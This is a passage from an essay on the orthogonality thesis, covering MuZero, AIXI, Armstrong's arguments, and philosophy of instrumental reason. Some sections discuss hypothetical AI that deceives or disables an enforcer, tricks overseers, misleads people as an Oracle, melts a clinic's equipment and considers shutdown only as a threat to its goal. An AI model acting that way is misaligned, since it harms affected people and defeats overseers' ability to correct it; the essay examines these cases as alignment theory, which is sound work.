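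The argument assumes that the agent's predictions cover whatever the new goal is about. An agent designed only to make paperclips might model the workshop's machines, wire and clips but not patients. A function that counts patients would then score both projects zero, and the agent would have to learn some medicine before it could pursue its new goal well. Replacing U therefore preserves capability only if the agent already knows much that its old goal didn't require.

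### Can planning skill be detached from its original goal?

Some learned planners don't have this wider knowledge. MuZero plays Go, chess and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of the game, which are the same whatever a player wants. MuZero's training teaches its model to predict rewards, the long-term value of positions, and the moves that MuZero's own search would favour, but not the next position on the board.

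In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how reliable such a model is. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for various courses of action with the rewards those actions produced. The predictions became less accurate the more the actions differed from those MuZero had taken while collecting its training data. Planning still improved MuZero's play, partly because its search favours familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

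He et al. did not give MuZero a new goal, but their results suggest that doing so would work badly. A new goal would often require unfamiliar actions, and the model would still predict the old rewards. A programmer who wanted MuZero to lose at Breakout in a nontrivial way would probably have to retrain much of it.

The prospects are better for agents with a wide range of abilities. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. They assumed that, for every goal of up to n steps, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that the agent's choices alone are then enough to work out roughly how likely each action is to have each result.

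The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and to observe which way it tries. This reveals which it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the underlying probability. If the true probability of some result is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.07 for one that can handle 101. An agent that can pursue long and varied goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, though one that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents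 also contain enough information to construct a model.

The theorem supports the idea that a highly capable agent's knowledge could serve many goals. But it assumes an agent that already pursues many goals on request, and a paperclip maximiser has only one final goal. Making paperclips on a vast scale would involve so many instrumental goals that the maximiser would probably need a general model too, though the theorem does not prove this. The theorem also shows only that the information is present. Extracting it and connecting it to a new goal may take much more work.

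*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a deeper objection. It argues that learned values keep an intelligent system's search for plans manageable, so a planner detached from them would have too many irrelevant options to consider. If that is right, the parts that plan and the parts that value are too closely linked for anyone to replace one and leave the other intact.

### The size of the space of possible minds

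Another argument for orthogonality appeals to the number of possible minds. All human brains have the same basic parts, so humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible designs, and the term "AI" covers almost everything outside it. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a million bits could specify. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, a number with more than 300,000 digits, so a claim that at least one of them has a certain property has that many chances to be true.

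Yudkowsky admits that this is an "exceptionally generic" argument, which would work equally well for any property of a mind. He still gives it some weight, and thinks it helps people stop picturing AI as a strange new kind of person. For example, someone who asks why a machine would make paperclips when it wouldn't enjoy it is assuming that every mind wants fun.

However many possible minds there are, none can have a contradictory property, just as none of the infinitely many whole numbers is both even and odd. A reader who commented on Armstrong's draft pointed out that an opponent of orthogonality believes most goals are contradictory in this way when combined with high intelligence. The opponent thinks they conflict with it as the goal of being stupid does, only less obviously. An answer to this opponent has to describe an agent that has the goal and show that the agent would work.

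Another reader pointed out that if a goal is any ranking of possible states of the world, there may be uncountably many goals, and so more goals than finite programs. Most goals would then never belong to any program. This barely weakens the thesis, because the restriction to tractable goals already excludes them. But it led the reader to propose the more modest claim that if an agent with goal G is possible, a much more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too.

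The mind-space argument gives weak orthogonality some initial plausibility, but it has no bearing on strong orthogonality, because such a large space of possible minds would also contain many agents with cumbersome designs.

### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky makes a better argument with his story about aliens who pay for paperclips, because he identifies the abilities that a paperclip maximiser would need and points out that people already have them. If people could do the necessary calculations for pay, a different mind could do them and act on the results without being paid.

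Yudkowsky also imagines the aliens offering a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip. Making paperclips would become everyone's top priority, but people would still grow food, since they couldn't make paperclips if they were starving. An agent can have a single overriding goal and still attend to everything the goal depends on.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares replace the aliens with a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. This person would not decide that cubes are boring and switch to something else unless it paid as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system".

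Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism if doing so led to more clips, provided it was a sufficiently good planner. Anyone who objects that it would ignore the subject and fall behind agents that enjoy physics is, he says, claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximiser does. This argument is less convincing for discoveries whose uses nobody could have foreseen. Still, a maximiser could learn from history that open-ended research tends to be useful, and set aside resources for it.

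This argument supports strong orthogonality by comparing an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with an equally intelligent one that makes them for money. The paid agent could do better only if the first agent's goal somehow made it less capable.

The main assumptions come in the step from paid workers to a mind that wants only paperclips. The people in the story learned to plan while pursuing many other things, including play, friendship and approval. Their example shows that an already capable mind could turn to making paperclips, but not that a mind which had never cared about anything else would become capable. The thesis requires only that such a capable mind could exist, however it came about. But anyone using the argument to predict what training will produce needs to know whether some goals help a mind acquire general abilities more than others do.

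The story also avoids the problem of keeping a goal, which bears on strong orthogonality. A paid worker does not need to preserve a love of paperclips, but a maximiser that rewrites its own program would have to carry its goal into each new version. Yudkowsky thinks it would refuse to change the goal, but he reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant chance, apparently below 50%, that only some tractable goals are stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. For example, the stable goals might all concern a system's own sense data, because a system may be unable to check properly that it has preserved any other kind. This would be bad because goals that are good for humans might be unstable.

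### AIXI

Mathematical definitions of ideal agents avoid some of these uncertainties. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe and weights each by the length of its description, halving the weight for each extra bit. It updates these weights as it makes observations, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but people can still prove things about how AIXI would behave.

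Armstrong argues that one can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal by rewarding the agent whenever the world is in the desired state. AIXI, whose definition works with any reward signal, is at least as successful as any other reward maximiser, up to a constant. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that can calculate the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. He concludes that the thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case.

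Like AIXI-tl, however, AIXI can have goals only about its sensory data. Armstrong wrote in a draft that his method worked for any utility function, but a reader objected, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. The difficulty is that the programs AIXI considers may describe the world in entirely different terms. One might describe atoms and another only patterns of pixels, so they share no "paperclip" item for a utility function to count. They have only AIXI's actions and observations in common. One could reward AIXI for each paperclip its camera shows, but then it would do just as well by putting a picture of paperclips in front of the camera. Armstrong mentions such problems with measuring goals but sets them aside.

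Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI beyond rewards. Their version can maximise any continuous utility function defined on the agent's history of actions and observations. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to total utility.

Wyeth and Hutter explain the restriction with an agent that gets a single reward the first time it takes a certain action. If it acts at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no best policy exists for this goal. This matters little for orthogonality, which requires only a highly capable agent, and one that acts at step 100 already gets 99% of the reward's upper limit. A more serious limitation is that even Wyeth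 and Hutter's generalised agent has goals only about its own history. AIXI is therefore proof that an ideal agent can pursue a wide range of goals about its inputs, but not that one can pursue paperclips themselves.

Yudkowsky uses formulas for agents with unlimited computing power as counterexamples to claims that every possible mind must want certain things, because these formulas allow any utility function within their class. A critic could reply that agents with realistic resources might be different, or that an agent able to examine and rewrite itself might be forced towards particular goals. Yudkowsky answers that researchers have also described agents that can reflect on themselves and keep their goals. As of early 2017, the time these designs needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example,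 exceeds four billion when n is 5.

None of these designs favours a particular utility function. Yudkowsky therefore says a critic must believe that researchers can make the designs efficient for an agent that protects all sapient life, for example, but not for one that makes paperclips. That would be surprising, but the designs are so far from practical that they are weak evidence about which goals an efficient agent could have.

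Armstrong tries to connect ideal agents to real ones with another thought experiment. Suppose an agent like AIXI, which can't exist in our world, has goal G and sets out to design the most effective agent with that goal that can exist here. If the agent it designs is highly intelligent, then a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible. But the thought experiment doesn't show that the design would be highly intelligent. If physical limits made every realistic agent with goal G mediocre, the designer would find the best of the mediocre ones.

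### Agents that people could build

For human-level AI, Armstrong starts with the variety of human goals, such as those of religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. He argues that if anyone has ever had a goal, people could build an AI with the same goal. This would be most straightforward if they could digitally copy that person's brain. They might then push the goal further, for example by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they might edit a copy of a dedicated charity worker so that it cared about the number of paperclips instead of the number of lives saved.

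Human variety is good evidence that people with roughly the same level of ability can have very different goals. But one of Armstrong's readers objected that some of his examples are not final goals, since some serial killers dislike their own compulsions. People also have many goals at once, and it is unclear whether removing all but the strangest would affect their abilities. Armstrong's opening examples, which include the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton, show that brilliant scientists can differ morally, but a handful of famous people cannot show whether intelligence and morality are correlated.

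Armstrong next observes that people can have a much wider range of instrumental goals than final ones. Somebody with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, without becoming any less intelligent. He proposes building both roles into one AI. One subsystem would be a capable planner that cared most about its own survival. The other would measure progress towards goal G and punish or erase the planner if it failed. This enforcer could be quite simple, since it would only have to recognise whether the planner was making progress. A company that pays its employees works in a similar way.

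This design could make a human-level system behave as if it wanted G, but the planner would still want to survive. It would benefit from deceiving or disabling the enforcer, and would get better at both as it became more capable. (Armstrong suggests that a planner resembling a human would soon adopt the enforcer's goals, as some hostages adopt their captors' goals.) The design also adds an enforcer that an agent with goal G wouldn't need. It therefore supports weak orthogonality for human-level systems, but not strong orthogonality.

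Armstrong offers a similar construction for superhuman AI, in which a committee of human-level AIs with goal G checks everything a superintelligence does. He accepts that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any group of human-level minds.

One of Armstrong's constructions uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could use the Oracle to predict the results of various actions, then choose the action that best achieves G. Armstrong argues that the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies orthogonality has to deny that Oracles are possible.

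But the human-level AI would need to think of the right questions. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10^20 versions, and asking the Oracle about each one would take more than 3,000 years at a billion questions per second. It would be faster to ask which plan best achieves G, but then the Oracle would be doing the planning. The argument would then depend on whether a superintelligent planner can work on any goal it is given, which critics doubt. Armstrong also assumes that the Oracle answers accurately whatever the answers are for. If every superintelligence ended up with the same final goal, as some critics believe, an Oracle might mislead people whose plans conflicted with that goal.

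Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must be able to devise actions, predict their results and choose the best. A critic would have to believe that only systems with certain goals can have this general skill, and that a system would lose it if its goals changed. A complete loss is hard to believe, but the skill could easily get worse. MuZero's model was least accurate for unfamiliar behaviour, and other systems may have learned to plan in ways that suit some goals better than others. The Oracle argument therefore supports weak orthogonality better than it supports strong orthogonality.

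### What a denier must accept

Armstrong also argues for the thesis by listing what someone must believe to deny it. If no efficient agent with some goal G can exist, then a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to make one, and so would a human society that tried for a million years. No training method or evolutionary pressure could produce one either, and no well-resourced society, human or alien, could achieve G even if it was highly motivated to. Armstrong thinks the claim about human society contradicts everything we know about human nature.

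Armstrong acknowledges that all of these claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so they will not persuade a critic who already has a reason to think that G and high intelligence are incompatible. One reader also thought that the example of human society supported the other side, because societies would accept very few goals as long-term aims. Armstrong answers worries about motivation by imagining a powerful being that threatens to destroy humanity unless people design an agent with goal G, and that promises never to run the agent. People would then have a strong reason to try, without any moral reason to refuse.

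For superintelligent AI that people might build, he gives a second list. Someone who denies the thesis must believe that:

1. There is a goal G such that an agent with G can build a superintelligence, and a superintelligence with G is possible, but the agent cannot build that one.
2. G cannot arise by accident, and errors do not greatly widen the range of goals that AI systems end up with.
3. Nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning abilities to a new use.
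4. A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. People can create an algorithm that takes certain actions if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that takes the same actions if they will switch it off.
6. Every AI will come to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
7. No method that anyone could think of would successfully constrain a superintelligence's goals.

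The fifth item comes from a trick for making an AI with the wrong goal do useful work. People could promise a benevolent AI some great good in return for a day's work on G, switch it off that evening, and start a fresh copy the next morning. The sixth comes from a plan to give an AI goals in a fictional world, such as a game, and then trade favours in that world for advice about the real world. Armstrong admits that these arguments may feel weaker than the others. An AI that suspected it would be switched off that evening would have no reason to cooperate, and a superintelligence might well suspect this.

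Some items on the list are easier to accept than Armstrong suggests. The paperclip maximiser is usually assumed to be able to outwit anyone who tries to stop it, so many people who believe in orthogonality also believe something like the fourth item. The third item is the hardest to accept as he words it, because it says that repurposing a planner is impossible. A critic of strong orthogonality could make the weaker claim that it is difficult.

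Armstrong's best argument is against what he calls convergence, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who suspected that their system's goals would converge on something else would try everything to prevent it, and the convergence view is true only if all of them would fail. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts to install a goal should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and errors might equally well produce many different ones.

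He considers a weaker view, incompleteness, on which there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. He admits his argument has less force against this view, because some goals might be possible in theory but unreachable in practice. Incompleteness would still contradict the thesis he is defending.

A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested another way to resist the thesis. Perhaps people could build a superintelligence with goal G, but any small change in its values would start a drift towards the right goal. They could then create a harmful AI on purpose but not by mistake. Armstrong said he would try to address this objection better, and the published paper adds that believers in convergence must think a self-improving agent cannot preserve its goal. This possibility requires separate arguments about self-modification and about whether intelligence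 leads to moral knowledge.

### From possible agents to likely ones

The arguments for orthogonality best support the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have any of a very wide range of tractable goals. It is hard to see what would prevent this, although no one has proved it for realistic agents with goals about the world. Armstrong says his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

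The case for strong orthogonality depends more on whether planning skill can be separated from the goal it developed with. The payment argument gives a good reason to expect that it can be in agents that can already work towards almost anything, but designers may still find some goals much harder to install or preserve than others.

These arguments give very little support to the likelihood claim. One reader of Armstrong's draft compared the space of all possible minds to the space of all possible arrangements of a person's molecules, a space that reveals almost nothing about what that person's children will be like. In a section of the draft that is absent from the published paper, Armstrong expected the thesis to narrow as people learned how AI systems would work. He thought it would probably have "pretty much collapsed" in practice by the eve of the first AIs. Building an AI with any goal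 would still be possible in theory, but the likely goals would be the ones its designers wanted or the particular ones their mistakes tended to produce.

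## In what sense does a utility function define what is "right" for an agent?

A utility function defines what is right for an agent in the sense that the right act is the one it ranks highest. "Right" can also mean that an act is effective, that the designers intended it, or that it is morally right, and an act can be right in some of these senses and badly wrong in others. Making paperclips can therefore be right for a paperclip maximiser under its utility function without being right in the way that kindness is right for people.

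### Four senses of "right"

Suppose a company builds an AI to run its paperclip workshop and gives it a utility function equal to the number of paperclips. A customer orders 600 clips, which will use up all the wire in stock. The AI could also melt down the equipment in the clinic next door. It estimates a 90% chance that this would provide steel for another 400 clips and a 10% chance that it would provide none. Its expected total is 600 + 0.9 × 400 = 960 clips if it melts the equipment and 600 if it doesn't, so it melts the equipment. The steel turns out to be good, and the AI makes 1,000 clips.

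| Sense of "right" | Test | Was melting the equipment right? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Did it produce more clips than the alternative would have? | Yes, 1,000 instead of 600 |
| Ranked highest | Did it have the highest expected utility, given the AI's beliefs? | Yes, 960 against 600 |
| Intended | Did the designers want the AI to do this? | No, they wanted it to fill the order and leave the clinic alone |
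| Moral | Was it morally right? | No, the patients lost their treatment |

An act can rank highest and still be ineffective. If the equipment had been mostly plastic, melting it would have added no clips, but it would still have been the best choice given what the AI believed. Donald Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, calls an act "rationally advisable" if it would serve the agent's ends in the actual world. People who ask for advice usually want to know which act would do that. Someone who asks the way to the station wants the road that leads there, even if another road looks better on their map.

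An act can also match the owner's intentions and still be immoral. If the owner had secretly wanted the clinic to close so that the company could buy the site, the AI's act would still have been wrong.

The AI may understand all this and correctly predict that the owner will be horrified and that nearly everyone will condemn what it did. It would take these reactions into account only if they affected the number of clips, for instance because a horrified owner would switch it off.

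### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with a sunny day. People can look out of the window, see that the sun is shining and work out that it is warm outside. To conclude that they ought to go out, they need a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. The word "better" makes this premise a value judgement, though the premise may seem too obvious to mention.

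Yudkowsky treats words like "better", "good" and "prudent" as ranking actions or outcomes. "It's better to go outside than to stay in" ranks going outside above staying in, while a statement about sunlight ranks nothing. Hume is best known for doubting that anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is", but Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that people can answer simple factual questions without first deciding what is better. For example, whether it is better to be outside may depend on whether it is sunny, but people can check whether it is sunny without answering the first question.

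Yudkowsky offers two ways to apply this to a paperclip maximiser. In the first, which one might call the own-ordering reading, the maximiser ranks things by "more paperclips" where people rank them by "better". It can reason about facts as well as anyone, because factual questions are separate from both orderings. When it takes a person apart to make paperclips, it is using an ordering in which the value of human life doesn't appear, rather than concluding that human life has little value.

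On the facts-only reading, the maximiser has no equivalent of "better". It answers factual questions such as "How many paperclips will result if I do this?" and "Which action would result in a large number of paperclips?" Yudkowsky argues that it needs no other kind. Its decision to take a person apart shows only that doing so leads to more paperclips. It neither holds nor rejects any view about what is right, much as a chess program can sacrifice its queen without any opinion on whether chess is worth playing.

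Yudkowsky prefers the facts-only reading because the own-ordering reading lets people restart the argument about orthogonality as an argument about which values are better justified. If the maximiser has something like a value system, people will ask why it doesn't see that human values are better justified. They may add that if such an intelligent being can't see this, perhaps human values aren't better justified. Replying that "better justified" belongs to yet another ordering, which the maximiser doesn't use either, still encourages people to imagine the maximiser defending its own standard of justification against theirs.

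On the facts-only reading, there is no such disagreement. If the maximiser rewrites its own program, it chooses the version it expects to produce the most paperclips, without considering whether that version is justified. An observer can learn from this which programs lead to more paperclips, but not which values are justified, or whether any values are better justified than others.

Two agents that both want paperclips may choose differently, as in the earlier choice between a factory and a workshop, because each picks the project with the higher expected value under its own utility function. The question "How many paperclips?" is therefore not always precise enough. But which project has the higher expected value under a given function is still a factual question, and a mathematician with no interest in paperclips could answer it.

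The mathematician, however, could work out the answer without acting on it, while the maximiser acts on it because its program connects the answer to its machinery. Some people would say that an agent with such a connection has values, since it ranks plans and acts on the ranking. This use of the word is reasonable and consistent with the facts-only reading, which implies only that the agent need not also believe its ranking is correct.

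An observer can use "right for the agent" as loose shorthand for "leads to the most paperclips" when describing a paperclip maximiser, just as a locksmith can speak of the right key for a lock. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that the maximiser has its own morality, deserving the same standing as human morality, though people sometimes take the phrase to mean this.

### Can the agent find its own function mistaken?

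If an agent's utility function is its only standard, it seems to follow that the agent could never conclude that the function is mistaken. One can set out the inference in four steps:

1. The agent compares options only by their expected utility under its function, U.
2. To find U mistaken, it would need a standard by which some other function was better.
3. It has no standard except U.
4. It would therefore have to judge U by U, and pursuing U normally has the highest expected utility under U.

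Suppose an agent whose utility function counts paperclips considers whether it should count staples instead. It would predict that it would make almost no paperclips after the change, and reject the idea. This comparison could not reveal that staples were the better thing to make. But it does not show that the paperclip-counting function is correct either, since an agent that started with a staple-counting function would keep it for the same reason.

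A maximiser can still discover that it was wrong about the strength of some wire, or that an instrumental goal it has pursued for years doesn't lead to more clips. It can even discover that, because of a programmer's typing error, its utility function is not the one the designers meant to write. This would be a true belief about the designers, but the agent would have no reason to act on it unless doing so led to more clips.

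An agent may also have a reason to give up a final goal without finding it mistaken. Hubin imagines a woman, Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. The relationship is hopeless, but as long as Amelia wants it, she keeps spending time and effort on it. She would achieve more of her other ends if she could stop wanting this one. Hubin concludes that it makes sense for her to extinguish the desire if she can do so easily enough, even though the desire itself is not irrational. An agent with only one final goal has no other ends to protect. It might still change its goal under pressure from powerful rivals, as in the counterexamples by Miller and colleagues, but only because the change would serve the goal it already had.

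Some goals leave more room for correction. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* contrasts the paperclip goal, which is complete as stated, with goals that refer to a property the agent has to discover. Suppose an agent's utility function scores outcomes by how well they fit what its owner would want after careful thought. If the agent learned that it had badly misjudged its owner, it could change almost everything it did. It would still be applying the same function, but it would seem to behave much more like someone who had changed their mind about what matters.

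The inference depends most on its third step, which is true of the paperclip maximiser by definition. People have many values and can use some of them to criticise others, as when someone decides that ambition has made them a bad parent. An agent with several goals and no fixed way of weighing them might do the same, so the maximiser example doesn't show that no intelligent agent could criticise its own goals.

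### Should it look for an objective goal?

A critic posting as DL has argued in several forum posts that an intelligent agent would not take its utility function as final. *Orthogonality Thesis seems wrong* argues that the thesis assumes no objective values exist, when they may not have been discovered yet, and that an intelligent machine would not treat a lack of evidence as proof that none exist. Commenters replied that the thesis makes no such assumption. They said it concerns whether an agent could have a particular goal, and that an agent could ignore objective values even if they existed.

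*Orthogonality Thesis is wrong* argues that an agent that doesn't know its goal should prepare for any goal, which in practice means gaining power. DL compares this to safety, since people are not safe merely because they know of no threats, and to regular health checks, which make sense even for people who feel well.

One commenter asked why the agent should care about being prepared. Each answer would invite another "why" until the answer was a claim about what the agent ought to do, which DL was supposed to be deriving from logic alone. The health checks also make sense because people already want to be healthy. Others pointed out that preparation can defeat some goals. An agent that gathers power in case it turns out to have a goal has already failed if that goal is to use as few resources as possible.

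In *Alignment is not intelligent*, DL applies the idea to an agent that does know its goal. A traveller who finds a mysterious object might sensibly put it in a backpack because it could be useful. DL argues that an intelligent agent should likewise allow that something unknown might matter far more than its present goal.

DL tests this with an agent that makes cups but knows that at midnight on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips. All it can do is start a paperclip factory, which begins production six hours after it is started. DL asked three chatbots when the agent would start the factory. ChatGPT and Gemini chose 6 p.m., so that the first clips would appear as the goal changed, and Claude chose midnight. The commenter debating with DL answered that the agent wouldn't care, because every starting time leads to the same number of cups.

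The commenter suspected that DL was imagining an agent that has a variable called "utility" and wants it to be as high as possible, whatever it measures. Such an agent, which the commenter called a "variable-called-utility maximizer", would prepare for the change because paperclips will raise the variable after midnight. But the agent in the example just wants cups. People find this hard to imagine, perhaps because many human goals are more like those of the agent DL imagined. Someone who hates chocolate but knows they will love it tomorrow may buy some today. The commenter explained that this person wants to enjoy their food both today and tomorrow, and only the means will change.

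The expected utility formula shows why a paperclip maximiser would not look for an objective goal just because one might exist. Suppose the search would use enough steel for ten clips. If U is the number of clips, the search lowers expected utility by ten unless it also leads to more clips, however likely it is that an objective goal exists. The agent uses only U, so it would give no weight to the objection DL would make, that the goal might matter a million times more than paperclips, because "matter" there refers to a different scale.

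Designers could build an agent whose utility function gave weight to finding and pursuing objective values, and it would behave much as DL recommends. Such an agent is perhaps more sensible than a paperclip maximiser, but DL has not shown that every intelligent agent must be like it.

### Functions that only summarise choices

The discussion so far applies to a prescriptive utility function, which is part of the agent. An observer fits a descriptive utility function to the agent's choices, so it cannot guide those choices or show that any of them was wrong.

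Hubin illustrates this with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who claims that even the stars obey him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys this king, because he orders only what would have happened anyway. An observer who fits a utility function to behaviour is in a similar position. The observer assigns the higher utility to whatever the workshop AI does, whether it melts the clinic's equipment or leaves the clinic alone.

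Hubin quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that with such definitions you can "hardly escape maximizing your own utility" unless you are inconsistent. Hubin thinks that even people who seem inconsistent can be described as maximizing utility, because behaviour alone can't distinguish the victim of a money pump from someone who happily pays to move through the rooms of a spa and return to the first.

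Some people think that principles of rationality just describe how certain judgements affect what people want. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that, on this view, "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" is only a prediction that you would be motivated to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it, and not a recommendation to go.

Hubin thinks it is nearly right that a genuine standard must be one the agent could violate, but gives a counterexample. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refused because it is wrong to harm innocent people was following a moral rule, even though pressing the button would not have harmed anyone and so would not have broken the rule. The king's orders are not a genuine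 standard because he fits them to people's behaviour, rather than people fitting their behaviour to the orders.

A prescriptive function doesn't have this problem. Suppose the workshop AI wrongly calculates that melting the equipment would yield only 500 clips, and so leaves the clinic alone. It has made the wrong choice according to its own function, although the designers and the patients would be glad of it. Amelia can also go wrong by her own standards. Hubin imagines that she tries to keep the peace with her mother because she believes this will improve their relationship, when only standing up to her mother would help. What Amelia wants most gives her a reason to change her approach, whether or not she realises it.

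For an agent without a distinct utility function, this reply works only if people can identify its goal in some other way, such as by observing how it responds to obstacles.

### Do the means have authority if the end has none?

Korsgaard (2008) also raises a deeper objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997. She argues that people can't be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have. Most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and many think it requires nothing else, a combination that Korsgaard argues is incoherent.

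Her argument, as Hubin reconstructs it, begins with the problem of the king. If a person's ends are simply whatever they actually pursue, nobody can fail to follow the rule about means, so the rule can't guide anyone. Failure is possible only if a person's ends can differ from what they actually do. If their ends are what they have reason to want, then reason applies to ends as well as means. If their ends are what they "really want", as opposed to what tempts them at the moment, the argument assumes that people ought to do what they really want, and that principle is not itself about taking means to ends.

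Korsgaard concludes that the authority of means-end reasoning, like that of morality, comes from the agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself. According to R. Jay Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001), she holds that choosing an end involves accepting a general principle about what one has reason to do. This acceptance makes the means binding and commits the person to the moral law. If all skilful planning involved such a commitment, a brilliant planner that cared only about paperclips would be impossible.

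Hubin accepts that means-end reasoning needs a starting point, but denies that the starting point must have authority of its own. He borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A by-law is valid because a council passed it under powers granted by a statute, and the statute is valid because it meets the legal system's most basic rule. According to Hart, the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and it defines what "valid" means within the system. Hart says that calling its validity merely "assumed" is like saying we assume, but can't prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length.

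In Hubin's view, an agent's ultimate ends play the same role. They are brute facts about the agent, and calling an act rationally advisable just means that it stands in the right relation to them. Hubin admits that this makes the verdict much less impressive, because it doesn't settle what anyone should do, all things considered. Hubin would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. By the same reasoning, melting the clinic's equipment could be rationally advisable for the workshop AI while everyone else had excellent reasons to stop it.

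Wallace challenges the link between planning and endorsement. People often show great skill in pursuing ends they think are bad. His examples are talented procrastinators and someone who decides, against their better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight and tracks down the one shop in town that sells it. Wallace calls this ability cleverness. He also thinks a rule of reason applies to these people, since someone determined to get the rum who made no effort to find a shop would be irrational in a further way.

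To explain how the rule can apply without making the rum worth buying, Wallace treats it as a demand for consistency. There are two ways to state the rule:

- If you intend an end and believe that it requires certain means, you ought to intend the means.
- You ought not to combine intending an end, believing that it requires certain means, and failing to intend those means.

Wallace defends the second version, which the drinker can satisfy either by going to the shop or by giving up on the rum. This version gives the drinker no reason to go to the shop. Similarly, someone who believes p, and that p implies q, may do better to give up p than to accept q.

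Wallace's examples are good evidence that people can plan well for ends they don't endorse. Like the story about people who make paperclips for pay, the examples are weaker evidence about a mind that has never cared about anything but paperclips. Wallace also disagrees with Hubin about human agency. He thinks rational agents need a capacity to choose that goes beyond having beliefs and desires, though he also thinks they can choose an end without judging it to be good.

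A more radical reply is to deny that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* argues that a genuine requirement must be one that people could violate and could reasonably be expected to follow. Finlay finds that no version of the rule meets both conditions, and offers an account based on desires instead.

On Yudkowsky's facts-only reading, one can accept much of what Korsgaard says and still defend orthogonality. If she is right that means have no authority unless some ends do, then a paperclip maximiser has no genuine reason to make paperclips, and its utility function doesn't define what it ought to do. But its program doesn't depend on any "ought". The maximiser would still predict which action leads to the most paperclips and take that action, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

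Korsgaard's argument would refute orthogonality only if systems without a commitment to their ends also planned worse. This is somewhat plausible for people, who abandon long projects when bored or tempted and often persevere because they think the project is worthwhile. But a maximiser with a single goal and no competing impulses would not need to think its goal worthwhile to keep pursuing it.

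## Is the utility function a judge of the agent or a part of it?

In the formula for expected utility, the utility function is a fixed standard outside the world. A real agent has to store and compute its function with physical machinery, and if it can act on the world, it may be able to change that machinery too. A critic of orthogonality can therefore argue that the function is part of the agent. On this view, a paperclip maximiser may stop wanting paperclips once it is clever enough to rewrite itself.

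### The function and the scorer

"Utility function" can mean a mathematical object or a piece of machinery. The mathematical object assigns numbers to outcomes, has no location and can't be damaged. The machinery, which one might call the scorer, computes these numbers when the agent compares plans. Damage to the scorer can change the numbers it produces without changing the mathematical function, just as a dropped calculator may show 15 for seven times two even though the answer is still 14.

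Several things can happen to a scorer that can't happen to a mathematical object. A programmer can edit it so that it counts staples. Radiation can flip a bit in its memory, and since computers often store the sign of a number in a single bit, one flip could turn 700 into −700 and make the agent avoid paperclips. The agent's planner can misread the scorer by looking up the wrong plan's score. Running the scorer also takes time and energy that the agent could use for something else.

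After the bit flips, the function "number of paperclips" still exists as a mathematical object, but it no longer describes what this agent pursues. An agent has a function as its goal only while some mechanism makes its choices follow that function. The function ranks outcomes, and the scorer is a part of the agent that can break. If an agent can rewrite its own scorer, what happens depends on whether its choices refer to the function or to the scorer.

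### Which function scores a rewrite?

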